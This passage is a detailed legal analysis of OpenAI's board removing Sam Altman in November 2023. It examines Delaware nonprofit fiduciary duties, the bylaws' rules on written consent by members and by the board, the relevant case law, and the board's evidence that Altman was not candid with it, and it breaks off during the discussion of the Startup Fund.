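# OpenAI's November 2023 Removal of Its Chief Executive under Nonprofit Fiduciary Law

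## The dismissal, the charity and the duties of its directors

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco organization behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The board governed OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), a Delaware charity that controlled a group of businesses investors valued at more than $80 billion. Its decision therefore fell under nonprofit fiduciary law, which sets out what the people who run a charity owe to it. Investors' losses, which received heavy news coverage that week, matter only a little under that law.

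### Five days in November

The nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. Three left between February and the end of May, according to OpenAI's annual tax filing for that year, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Nobody replaced them. The last to leave, the former congressman Will Hurd, had given outsiders a majority, and his departure left the board evenly split between three OpenAI executives and three outsiders. The executives were Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist). The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed one executive's vote to form a majority. Sutskever joined them, and those four directors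 dismissed Altman.

- 17 November. The board announced that Altman would leave both his post and his seat, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as OpenAI (2023) put it in *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job; he quit the same day, and by evening SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) had word of three more departures.
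- 18 November. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board opened talks.
- 19 November. The talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
- 20 November. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board did.
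- 21–22 November. Late on the 21st in California, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, in the chair, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Shear's tenure had lasted two days, by the count in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

OpenAI gave different dates in its tax return, which Altman signed a year later. It listed him as director and chief executive through 19 November and as chief executive again only from 29 November. It listed Shear as chief executive for the ten days between, and did not list Murati as an officer. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner remained directors in the return through 29 November. That date presumably reflects the time it took to complete a deal struck on the 21st. The 19 November date is odder, since the board had announced on the 17th that Murati's appointment took effect immediately.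 If the return is right, the three directors who had agreed to leave stayed in office for another week and still owed the nonprofit the same duties during that time.

### Who controlled the business

OpenAI began in December 2015 solely as a charity. A charity cannot sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. So they created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit, in which investors could earn a limited return.

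By November 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's businesses through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company whose main function was to manage the companies below it. (GP stands for general partner, the partner entitled to run a partnership.) OpenAI GP controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft had bought its minority stake, along with OpenAI Holdings, LLC and Aestas, LLC, two companies in the chain between the other investors and the business. OpenAI set out these links in a schedule to the tax return. In an earlier version of the structure the main businesses were called OpenAI LP and OpenAI LLC, and *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) uses those names. OpenAI GP has the same position in both versions.

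The charity at the top of OpenAI's structure controlled the subsidiaries but had little else in 2023. It had two employees and assets of about $22.7 million. It also held a small investment interest in the subsidiaries and the right to all profit above the caps on what investors and employees could receive. That right could in theory have become worth more than all the rest, but it produced nothing that year.

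Altman held office in both the nonprofit and its subsidiaries. The return lists him as a director, the president and the chief executive of the nonprofit, working five hours a week for it and thirty-five for related companies, which paid his entire reported salary of $64,957. On the day of the dismissal, SiliconANGLE called him chief executive of OpenAI LP. The board did not distinguish between the two jobs when it announced his departure "as CEO", but it could remove him from both. As an officer of the nonprofit he answered directly to its board, which could remove him from his position in the subsidiaries through OpenAI GP.

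Investors had no vote in any of this. The nonprofit is a nonstock corporation, so it has no shareholders. The votes that shareholders would otherwise have belong to "members", and at OpenAI the members were the directors themselves, so the directors elected the board.

The second reason is that investors had agreed to it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz report that everyone who put money into OpenAI LP signed a partnership agreement under which the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership in line with the charity's purposes. Seven months before the dismissal, the notice on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) stated that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that there might never be a profit. Altman himself testified to the United States Senate in May 2023 that each director had to act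 to further the mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize the design of OpenAI's governance. They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors and whom investors cannot replace. They know of only two firms that have ever had guardians so fully insulated, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and in their view both arrangements ended with harm to investors and a setback for the mission. Two cases are not many to generalize from, as they partly concede. Their criticism may be a good reason not to invest in such a company, but it does not show that the four directors exceeded their rights. Fried and Reiter accept that whatever duties such directors owe to investors do not stop them from putting the mission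 first.

### The purpose the directors had to serve

A charity's certificate of incorporation, the document filed with the state to create it, states its charitable purpose. OpenAI's certificate has had two versions, and commentators often confuse them.

OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation dates from 8 December 2015, and a copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The nonprofit's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and the nonprofit would seek to "open source" it (release it for anyone to use) where applicable. The corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain, and its property was irrevocably dedicated to its purposes. The certificate does not mention artificial general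 intelligence (AGI).

OpenAI amended the purpose in its certificate of incorporation on 23 April 2020, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a later restructuring. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, two law scholars at UCLA, quote more of the new text in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). In the part they quote, a looser undertaking to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit replaces the earlier one on open source. The new wording follows OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically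 valuable work".

The 2020 wording had been in force for three and a half years when the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents in the 2023 return. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, writing soon after the events, quote the 2015 wording as if it still applied. OpenAI (2025), defending its restructuring in a letter to California's attorney general, made roughly the opposite mistake and traced the AGI mission back to a conversation around a kitchen table before the founding. The founders may well have had that mission in mind, but it was not in the wording they filed.

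The dismissal is easier to defend under the 2020 purpose clause than under the 2015 one. The 2015 clause made funding and distributing AI technology the purpose, so a board that put OpenAI's own growth at risk for the sake of oversight would have found its decision hard to justify. Such a board has a respectable argument under the 2020 clause, which makes the purpose a good outcome for humanity, whoever builds the technology, and treats building it as one means to that end. The directors also could not have redrafted the clause to suit the business. Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that redirecting a charity's assets to a new purpose usually requires the involvement of the attorney general and the approval of a court, which must first find the old purpose unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

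### Care, loyalty and obedience

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and charity directors are no exception.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The directors of a charity hospital neglect this duty if they sell a building after ten minutes' discussion without asking anyone what it is worth.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not for private interests. A hospital director, for example, breaches it by quietly steering the cleaning contract to a brother's firm at an inflated price.

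The duty of obedience, which is particular to charities, requires directors to keep the organization faithful to its stated purpose. Directors of a charitable hospital would breach it by closing the wards and spending the endowment on an opera house, even if they had studied the plan carefully and gained nothing from it. Lawyers disagree about whether obedience is a separate duty or just part of what loyalty and care require of a charity's directors.

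A court reviewing a board's decision starts with the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. Anyone challenging the decision has to overcome that presumption, and the court does not ask whether it would have decided the same way. The rule protects directors who interview several candidates for chief executive and make a choice that turns out to be disastrous, and it applies to dismissals as much as appointments.

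A challenger can overcome the presumption by proving that most of the directors who made the decision had a personal stake in the outcome or acted in bad faith, or by proving a failure of care, which requires showing gross negligence. Gross negligence is much worse than a mistake or ordinary carelessness, and Delaware judges have described it as reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason. In the best-known example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence where directors had approved the sale of their company in a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute oral presentation and without a valuation study.

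This forgiving standard favors the four directors more than the public debate of November 2023 would suggest. They could have been wrong about Altman, announced his removal clumsily and been surprised by the reaction, and still have kept the rule's protection. But the rule covers only decisions a board has the power to make, so good faith and careful preparation would not protect the four directors if they lacked the authority to act as they did.

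### Why corporate standards apply to a charity

Charities can also be trusts, and the law is stricter with trustees than with corporate directors. A trustee can be liable for mere carelessness. A court can undo a trustee's purchase from the trust even if the price was fair, whereas a director's conflicted deal may stand if it was fair or if informed, disinterested colleagues approved it. It was once unclear which rules should govern a charitable corporation. In the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court applied corporate standards to the directors of a family foundation set up as a nonstock corporation. The reasoning is that founders who choose the corporate form also choose the law that comes with it. OpenAI's founders chose that form, so a reviewer should generally look for gross negligence, bad faith or a disabling conflict, rather than ask what a prudent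 trustee would have done.

The court added a duty that has no counterpart for an ordinary company. Such a foundation exists to do one kind of charitable work, not business in general, so the people in charge of it owe "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it. *Not for Private Gain* relies heavily on these passages to oppose a plan to give up the nonprofit's control of the business permanently. Dismissing an officer is a much smaller and more reversible step, and only an unusual dismissal would threaten a charity's goals in that sense.

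Commentators disagree about whether this was an unusual dismissal. The directors had a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets, and in November 2023 these two aims conflicted. Advancing the goals might have required the board to remove a chief executive it could no longer supervise, and on that basis Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz conclude that the directors were acting responsibly. But the board might also have needed to avoid endangering the one business that made the charity important, in order to protect its assets. Fried and Reiter write that the attempt to remove him nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors.

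Neither argument settles the matter. The first depends on what the directors knew, and Aprill and her co-authors, who wrote before most of the evidence came out, say only that the directors "seemed to be concerned" about supervision. The second relies on the outcome, but courts judge directors on what they knew or should have found out when they decided. The near-collapse therefore counts against the four directors only to the extent that they could have foreseen it.

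### The questions in order

Someone reviewing the events of November 2023 has to answer the following questions in order, because a board cannot rely on its good judgment to defend a decision it had no power to make.

1. Did four of six directors have the legal power to dismiss Altman, and to take the chair from Brockman, without telling either of them beforehand?
2. What evidence did they have that Altman had not been candid with the board?
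3. Did they inform themselves, take advice and plan for the consequences well enough to stay clear of gross negligence?
4. Did the charitable purpose, in its 2020 wording, call for the dismissal, merely permit it, or count against it?
5. When the board reversed itself within five days and most of its members agreed to leave, did that decision meet the same duties?
6. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary in March 2024. How much can its findings prove?
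7. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Who can dismiss the chief executive now, and on what grounds?
8. Who, if anyone, could have asked a court to undo the dismissal or the reinstatement?

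## Whether four directors could dismiss him without telling the other two

Four of the six directors of the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. could lawfully dismiss Altman as chief executive without telling him or Brockman, but only if they first expelled both men from the board. The board could dismiss its chief executive for any reason or none, but the bylaws entitled every director to notice of a board meeting and required every director's signature on a decision made in writing without a meeting. However, the six directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of the members could expel a director immediately and without warning.

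### What the board could do

The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, and OpenAI attached a copy to the registration form it sent to California's attorney general in 2017.

Under Article VI, the president is the chief executive. The board elects the officers each year, they serve "at the pleasure of the Board", and the board may remove any of them "with or without cause". The only qualification concerns employment contracts. A dismissed officer who had one might have a claim for money, but would have no right to the job. So the four directors' power to dismiss Altman did not depend on proving that he had misled them. The truth of that accusation matters to the later question of whether they used the power properly.

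Brockman's position was more complicated because he was a director, chaired the board and had a job running the business. The 2016 bylaws do not provide for a chair. They say that the nonprofit's president presides at board meetings and that the board may appoint whatever other officers it likes. Brockman's post as chair must have come from a board resolution or a later amendment, and if the board could appoint him to it, the board could presumably remove him. But only the members could remove him as a director, unless the certificate of incorporation gave the board the same power, and the 2015 certificate did not.

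Directors can act at a meeting or in writing. Any two of them can call a special meeting, but Article IV, section 8 requires that each director get four days' notice by first-class mail, or 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically. The notice must give the date, place and time but need not give the purpose. More than half the directors in office make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

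D'Angelo and Toner, for example, could have emailed the whole board on a Wednesday morning to call a meeting for Friday afternoon without stating its purpose, then won the vote four to two. Altman, as president, would have presided. This was the standard way to dismiss him, and it would not have required anyone to disclose the accusations in advance. But it would have given Altman and Brockman two days to try to find out why the meeting had been called.

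Directors can also act without a meeting by signing a written consent. This needs no notice, but under Article IV, section 11 every director has to consent. Section 141(f) of the Delaware General Corporation Law contains the same rule. A bylaw can make written consent harder but cannot allow it with only a majority of the board. Section 114 extends the statute to nonstock corporations, including charities. The four directors therefore could not have dismissed Altman by written consent unless he and Brockman also signed.

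### What the members could do

Under Article II, the nonprofit's members are its current directors. Membership begins when a director joins the board and ends immediately when the director leaves. Only the members may elect or remove directors, set the number of directors, or amend the bylaws. They may remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

Article II, section 2 also lets members act in writing, "without prior notice" and without a meeting, if the number who sign equals the number of votes they would need at a meeting that every member attended. Section 228 of the Delaware statute has a matching rule for nonstock corporations. The same six people therefore needed six signatures to act as directors and four to act as members.

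Press accounts tend to conflate removing directors with replacing a chief executive. An article carried by AIPressRoom described Sutskever and the three independent directors as the majority needed "to make changes without notice" under the initial bylaws. That is correct for removing directors but not for replacing a chief executive, which was not among the members' powers.

A related simplification came out of *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, challenged OpenAI's turn toward profit. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, that dismissing the chief executive used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board and now takes two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors. A simple majority was enough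 at a meeting, but not for a document that four directors signed while six were in office.

### Counting to four

| Route | Warning to Altman and Brockman | Votes needed | Open to the four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | 48 hours, without the subject | Majority of directors present (four if all six attend) | Yes, but not in secret |
| Board's written consent | None, but both must sign | Six of six | No |
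| Members' written consent, then board's written consent | None beforehand | Four of six members, then four of four directors | Yes, in secret |

The last route has four steps.

1. Four members sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman as directors. Four is a majority of six.
2. They deliver it to the nonprofit. A paper copy could go to the secretary, to the principal place of business or to the registered office, which in 2015 was the address of a commercial agent in Wilmington, Delaware. Delivery there would have alerted nobody in San Francisco. An email was riskier, because under the 2016 wording electronic delivery to the secretary or the principal office counted only if the board had already approved it by resolution.
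3. Altman and Brockman stop being directors, and so stop being members. The board now has four directors.
4. Those four sign a board consent that dismisses the chief executive and appoints a successor. They are unanimous, because nobody else is left.

The four could have signed everything in one sitting, because Section 141(f) allows a person to sign a board consent that takes effect when a stated event happens later, such as the removal of the other two directors.

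The board had a procedural reason to remove Brockman as a director while asking him to stay in his job, a decision that looked odd at the time. If the four had removed only Altman from the board, five directors would have remained, and a written consent dismissing him as chief executive would have needed Brockman's signature. The four may have had other reasons. Sutskever confirmed in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* of 1 October 2025 that he had written a memo critical of Brockman, as well as the one about Altman, and had sent it to the board.

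The plan needed all four votes. If any one of the four had changed sides before the first step, the members would have split three to three, short of a majority, and the plan would have failed. Changing sides afterward had much less effect. By the morning of 20 November, Sutskever had signed the employees' petition for Altman's return, according to a text message from Murati quoted in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). But by then the board had only four directors, and the other three were a majority.

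Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but that it "was not feasible" until several directors left in quick succession. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, so he would have needed five votes. After the departures he needed four, which he and the three outside directors could provide. The last to leave, Hurd, did so by the end of May according to OpenAI's tax return, or on 13 July according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. On either date, a four-vote majority was possible for at least four months before Altman was removed.

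Altman's side could also have used the members' powers. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on 22 November, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority and let him choose every future director. Gwern was right about the consequence, because the remaining board of five would have included three executives, who could have elected new directors by written consent without notifying D'Angelo or McCauley.

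It skips a step, though, because the three executives were only half of the six members. Without an outsider's vote, they could not have expelled Toner and would have needed her to resign. That was plausible, since Sutskever, whose vote each camp needed, testified that he had at one point expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave.

### What the four signed, and when

The trial evidence points to written consent. Field, a reporter for *The Verge*, describes a document dated 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, in which Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Altman's testimony fits that date. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, report his account of the call in which he learned of his dismissal. He told the directors that announcing it in a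 blog post was a terrible way to do it, and they answered that it was too late to stop. Their answer strongly suggests that they had not joined the call to deliberate.

Brockman's account is also consistent with this. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Fan and Nguyen repeat his statement that only one member of the management team knew of the dismissal in advance. He meant Murati, whom the four had just appointed.

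The document of the 16th is a board decision, however, because only the board can replace an officer. If Altman and Brockman were still directors when it took effect, it needed six signatures and had only four. Field writes that the four signed unanimously, a word that fits only a board of four, but she does not mention a members' consent. She was a reporter summarizing an exhibit and may not have meant the word in its legal sense.

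Other evidence about the order is mixed. OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal supports the lawful sequence, because it described the board as consisting of only the four directors, as Fortune (2023) reported on 18 November. Whoever drafted that description thought that Altman had already lost his board seat and that Brockman had lost his seat as well as the chair.

Loeber's account is less favorable to the four directors. In it, the board dismissed Altman on the 17th at a surprise meeting that everyone but Brockman attended, then removed Brockman minutes later at a second surprise meeting. Taken literally, that sequence would have invalidated Altman's dismissal, because Brockman was still a director during the first meeting and had not waived his right to notice. He was not told about the meeting and did not attend. Under the bylaws, Altman waived his own right to notice by attending, unless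 he came only to object that the meeting was unlawful.

Loeber's account of two meetings is probably wrong if read literally. The meetings make more sense as calls in which the four directors announced decisions they had already made in writing, since people naturally date a dismissal from when they hear of it. A 20 November article on OpenAI's structure (Fortune, 2023) also places the two removals together on the Friday and reports that Brockman resigned from the company shortly afterward.

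OpenAI's 2023 tax return lists Altman as a director through 19 November. If that date is right, he was still on the board when the four directors signed their consent, and it was invalid without his signature. But Altman signed the return a year later, and OpenAI's statement on the day of his removal is better evidence of who its directors were.

The four directors therefore most likely signed a members' consent and then a board consent, and the calls on the 17th were to break the news. They evidently had lawyers, since witnesses at the trial accused the board of following bad legal advice (Atkins, 2026). A lawyer who advised four directors to sign instead of meet would have known that a board consent must be unanimous. But Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced, so the directors may have made mistakes with the paperwork. Only the members' consent, with its date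 and proof of delivery, would settle the question.

### Whether the 2016 rules still applied

OpenAI had probably changed its bylaws by 2023, or else had stopped following them. The 2016 version allows at most seven directors, but the nonprofit had nine at once at the beginning of 2023. The board also had a chair, which is another sign of change. OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents during 2023, so the rules in force that November were presumably the same as at the start of the year.

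If the members had ignored the limit of seven, someone could argue that Toner, who joined in 2021 when the board was already full, was never validly a director. Even without her, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley were a majority of the five remaining members. Once they had expelled the other two, those three would have been the whole board and could have signed unanimously.

An unknown amendment to the bylaws probably did not close this route, because the statute also authorizes each step. Section 141(k) lets a majority of a company's shareholders remove directors with or without cause, and section 141(j) extends this to the members of a nonstock corporation. Section 228 lets the members act by written consent, without notice, unless the certificate says otherwise. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck down a bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote to remove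 directors in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), because the statute requires only a majority. A change to the certificate, however, could have closed the route.

### A certificate without members

The seventh article of the nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation reads, "The corporation shall not have any members." Bylaws adopted four weeks later made every director a member. Under section 109(b) of the statute, bylaws may not conflict with the certificate, and in *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990) the Delaware Supreme Court called a bylaw that conflicts with the certificate a nullity.

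A lawyer attacking the dismissal could argue that if the nonprofit had no members, nobody could sign a members' consent. The board could not expel directors either, because the bylaws allow that only if the certificate does, and the 2015 certificate contains no such provision. On this argument, Altman and Brockman were still directors on 16 November, a board consent needed six signatures, and the dismissal had no effect.

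The reply begins with section 102(a)(4) of the statute, under which nonstock corporations "shall have members". A court would look for a reading of the certificate consistent with that requirement. The obvious reading is that the seventh article rules out only members other than the directors, such as donors who might otherwise claim a vote. The same small group of founders produced both documents within a month, so they are very unlikely to have meant the first to cancel the second.

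The nonprofit also operated for years as though it had members. Its 2017 registration form lists three directors, Christopher Clark, Musk and Altman. Everyone on the board in November 2023 except Altman joined later, and under the bylaws only members could elect them. If Brockman argued that there were no members, he would therefore cast doubt on his own seat. He could answer that the sitting directors had filled the vacancies themselves, as the statute allows by default. Musk's lawyers accepted the bylaws' version in later litigation against OpenAI, describing Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former director, as members until they resigned, which Zilis did in March 2023.

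The conflict may also have disappeared before 2023. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes a trial exhibit that is a certificate dated 8 December 2015. But its purpose clause is the one about artificial general intelligence that OpenAI adopted in April 2020, so the exhibit must contain the amended text. OpenAI could have deleted the sentence about members when it rewrote that clause, but it may not have.

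This is the best technical argument against the dismissal. A court would probably reject it, but the four directors relied on a power they appeared not to have under one of the charity's founding documents. They could have avoided the problem by holding a board meeting with proper notice.

### Whether the secrecy wronged them

A decision can comply with every rule and still be unfair. Since *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), Delaware courts have therefore reviewed corporate acts for both legal power and equity, meaning whether people used that power fairly.

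Failing the first test is worse because it makes an act void, meaning that it never had legal effect. An act that fails only the second is voidable, so it stands unless a court sets it aside, and the court may refuse if the challenger waited too long or went along with it. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Co.* (1972), the Court of Chancery treated directors' acts at special meetings as void because the meetings lacked the notice their bylaws required. If the four skipped the members' consent, the dismissal of 16 November had a defect of that kind, although sections 204 and 205 of the statute have let boards and the court repair such defects since 2014. If the four acted in the right order, Altman and Brockman could complain only about fairness.

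The other two directors had no right to advance warning under the rules for members. Section 228(e) requires prompt notice afterward to members who did not sign, and the four told both men the next day. The notice must state what the signers did but need not give their reasons, so the four did not breach the section by refusing to go into details with Altman.

*Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) is the leading case on directors who hide a plan from a fellow director until the board meets. Joseph Adlerstein was the founder, chairman and chief executive of SpectruMedix, a struggling maker of scientific instruments, and he controlled most of its votes. The other two directors secretly arranged to issue new shares that would give an outside investor voting control. They first told him of the plan at a board meeting, where they also dismissed him. The Court of Chancery undid their actions because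 Adlerstein was entitled to know of the plan in time to decide whether to use his votes to remove one or both of them before the meeting.

The procedure in *VGS v. Castiel* (2000) was closer to OpenAI's. Two of the three managers of a satellite venture signed a written consent that merged the company into a new one and stripped the third, David Castiel, of control. Castiel had the power to replace one of the two, and they kept the plan from him so that he would not use it. The court held that they had breached their duty of loyalty, even though the law allowed them to act by written consent without notice.

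The Delaware Supreme Court then limited the relief available to such a victim. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), directors of a software company told its founder at a board meeting that they had replaced him as chief executive. He said they had deceived him about their plans, but he cooperated with the change and waited about seven months to sue. The court ruled that such deception makes a board's act voidable, not void, and that he had lost the right to challenge it. It added that directors have no general right to know the agenda of a regular meeting in advance.

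*OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016) did not settle how far the rule extends. The company and its chief executive, Alan Morelli, sued directors who had secretly worked to remove him after an employee accused him of sexual harassment. The directors won at trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed but declined to adopt everything the trial court had written about ambushes. Either side in the OpenAI dispute could therefore cite the case, but only as weak support.

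Adlerstein and Castiel each held a power he could have used if warned, but Altman and Brockman held only two of the six votes. They needed a third to block a members' consent, and a fourth to expel an opponent or add a friendly director. With forty-eight hours' notice, they could only have tried to change a colleague's mind.

The chance to argue before the vote mattered a great deal in practice, because one changed vote would have saved Altman, and Sutskever changed his position within three days of the announcement. The law gives directors notice of meetings partly so that they can argue, and it is not obvious why someone with enough votes to win should get more protection than someone who might have persuaded a colleague. Still, the decisions in favor of Adlerstein and Castiel rest on the votes they controlled, and a court would have to extend those decisions to help someone in Altman's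 position.

The two men have a stronger complaint about the maneuver itself. The rules on notice and unanimity exist to protect directors who disagree with the majority. If four people can vote as members to expel the dissenters and then act unanimously as directors, the rules fail to protect dissenters when they need it. Ordinary shareholders may usually vote in their own interest, but these members were also directors of a charity, so a court could examine how they used their votes.

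In the same document, the founders required board consents to be unanimous and gave the members an unrestricted power to remove directors at any time and without notice. Altman had been a director since the early days and served under those terms for years. The four directors already had a majority and could have dismissed him at an open meeting with the same four votes, whereas the managers in *Castiel* used the maneuver to seize one.

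The four directors are more open to challenge for withholding information. Sutskever testified that he sent his 52-page memo on Altman only to the independent directors because he was having the discussions only with them, and he feared that Altman would find a way to make those discussions disappear. Directors are normally entitled to see what their colleagues see. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery recognized exceptions, including one for a committee that the board has openly formed and one for a director whose interests have plainly become adverse to the company's. The second exception might cover Altman once the others were considering his dismissal, but it fits Brockman less well because the four wanted Brockman to stay.

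The bylaws offered a cleaner solution under Article V, which let a majority of the directors in office create a committee with most of the board's powers. At a properly noticed meeting, the same four votes could have set up a committee of the three outsiders to examine Altman's conduct in private. But Altman and Brockman would then have known about the inquiry, and the four were determined to keep it from them.

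## The evidence that he had not been candid with the board

The four directors had good reason to think they could not rely on what Altman told them. The strongest evidence came from their own dealings with him. Toner said he had not disclosed that he controlled OpenAI's venture fund, and McCauley testified that he had attributed to her an opinion about a colleague that she never gave. Much of the other evidence came from one executive, Murati, and concerned how Altman ran the company more than what he told the board. Altman denies deceiving anyone, but he has publicly addressed few of the incidents in detail.

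### Why a board depends on candor

Nonprofit directors oversee the people who run the organization, as Schizer, the Columbia law professor, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman*. He also testified, Piedmont Exedra reports, that a board cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. OpenAI's outside directors depended heavily on this information. Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

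Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. Directors who have stopped believing an officer can no longer rely on his reports in good faith, so the protection is of little use to them.

Officers have corresponding duties. In a case about McDonald's, decided ten months before Altman's dismissal, the Court of Chancery held that officers must report warning signs to the board. *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020) concerned a chief executive who negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could greatly increase his own pay afterward. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead. It treated information as material if it was important enough to matter to directors when making decisions, so a chief executive can fail the board by withholding such information.

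The board needed no cause to dismiss Altman, so a reviewer would ask only whether the four directors honestly believed the reason they gave and whether it had some rational basis. Directors may act on hearsay (secondhand accounts of what someone else said or did) that a court might exclude. Hearsay is still weaker evidence than a firsthand account, because the person repeating it cannot say whether it is true.

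The board's announcement said that Altman's lack of candor had hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (reprinted in Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). According to Lopatto and Field, Sutskever told the jury that the board chose the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully. The phrase covers omissions and half-truths as well as lies, and it does not imply intent. But the announcement applied it only to Altman's communications with the board. If Altman misled Murati, the directors had reason to doubt what he told them too, but misleading her was not in itself misleading the board.

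The board gave the same reason again on Sunday 19 November. In a second statement, quoted by Field, it blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" for undermining the directors' ability to supervise the company. The directors gave this explanation before anyone sued, so they did not invent it for a lawsuit.

Most of the details came out later. Toner gave some on a podcast in May 2024, not under oath. She, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all gave sworn depositions in 2025. At the trial in May 2026, the jury watched video of the three women's testimony and heard Sutskever in person. Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a deposition passage printed in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026),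 McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed. She was mostly answering yes to a lawyer's descriptions of them, so the wording is the lawyer's.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but the experience led her to believe that Altman had no interest in helping the board oversee the company. McCauley confirmed that his failure to tell the board beforehand was one of the six incidents. Both women were under oath and knew firsthand what they had been told.

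Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported them. She testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that a launch of that size had happened without any communication to the board, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she had reasons to help his case. But she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, and two directors with no tie to Musk swore to the same thing on this point.

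The reports of Altman's testimony contain no specific answer about the launch, but he could reasonably say that it seemed too routine to bring to the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" built on a model from a series that its customers were already using. Sutskever and Brockman were also directors, and as chief scientist and president they must have known about the launch in advance, so either could have told the outside directors.

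Three directors shared in this omission, but keeping the board informed was mainly Altman's job. Nobody disputes that the outside directors learned of OpenAI's most important product from the internet. They kept him on for almost a year afterward, so the launch matters mostly as the beginning of a pattern.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI set up its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. In Toner's account, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board and Altman to find out. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman, as Toner understood it, owned the fund.

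They objected that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering help and staff time, while the benefit might not come back to OpenAI's investors. They also objected that Altman had not told his colleagues about his stake in the fund. He sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, which Toner took to mean one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

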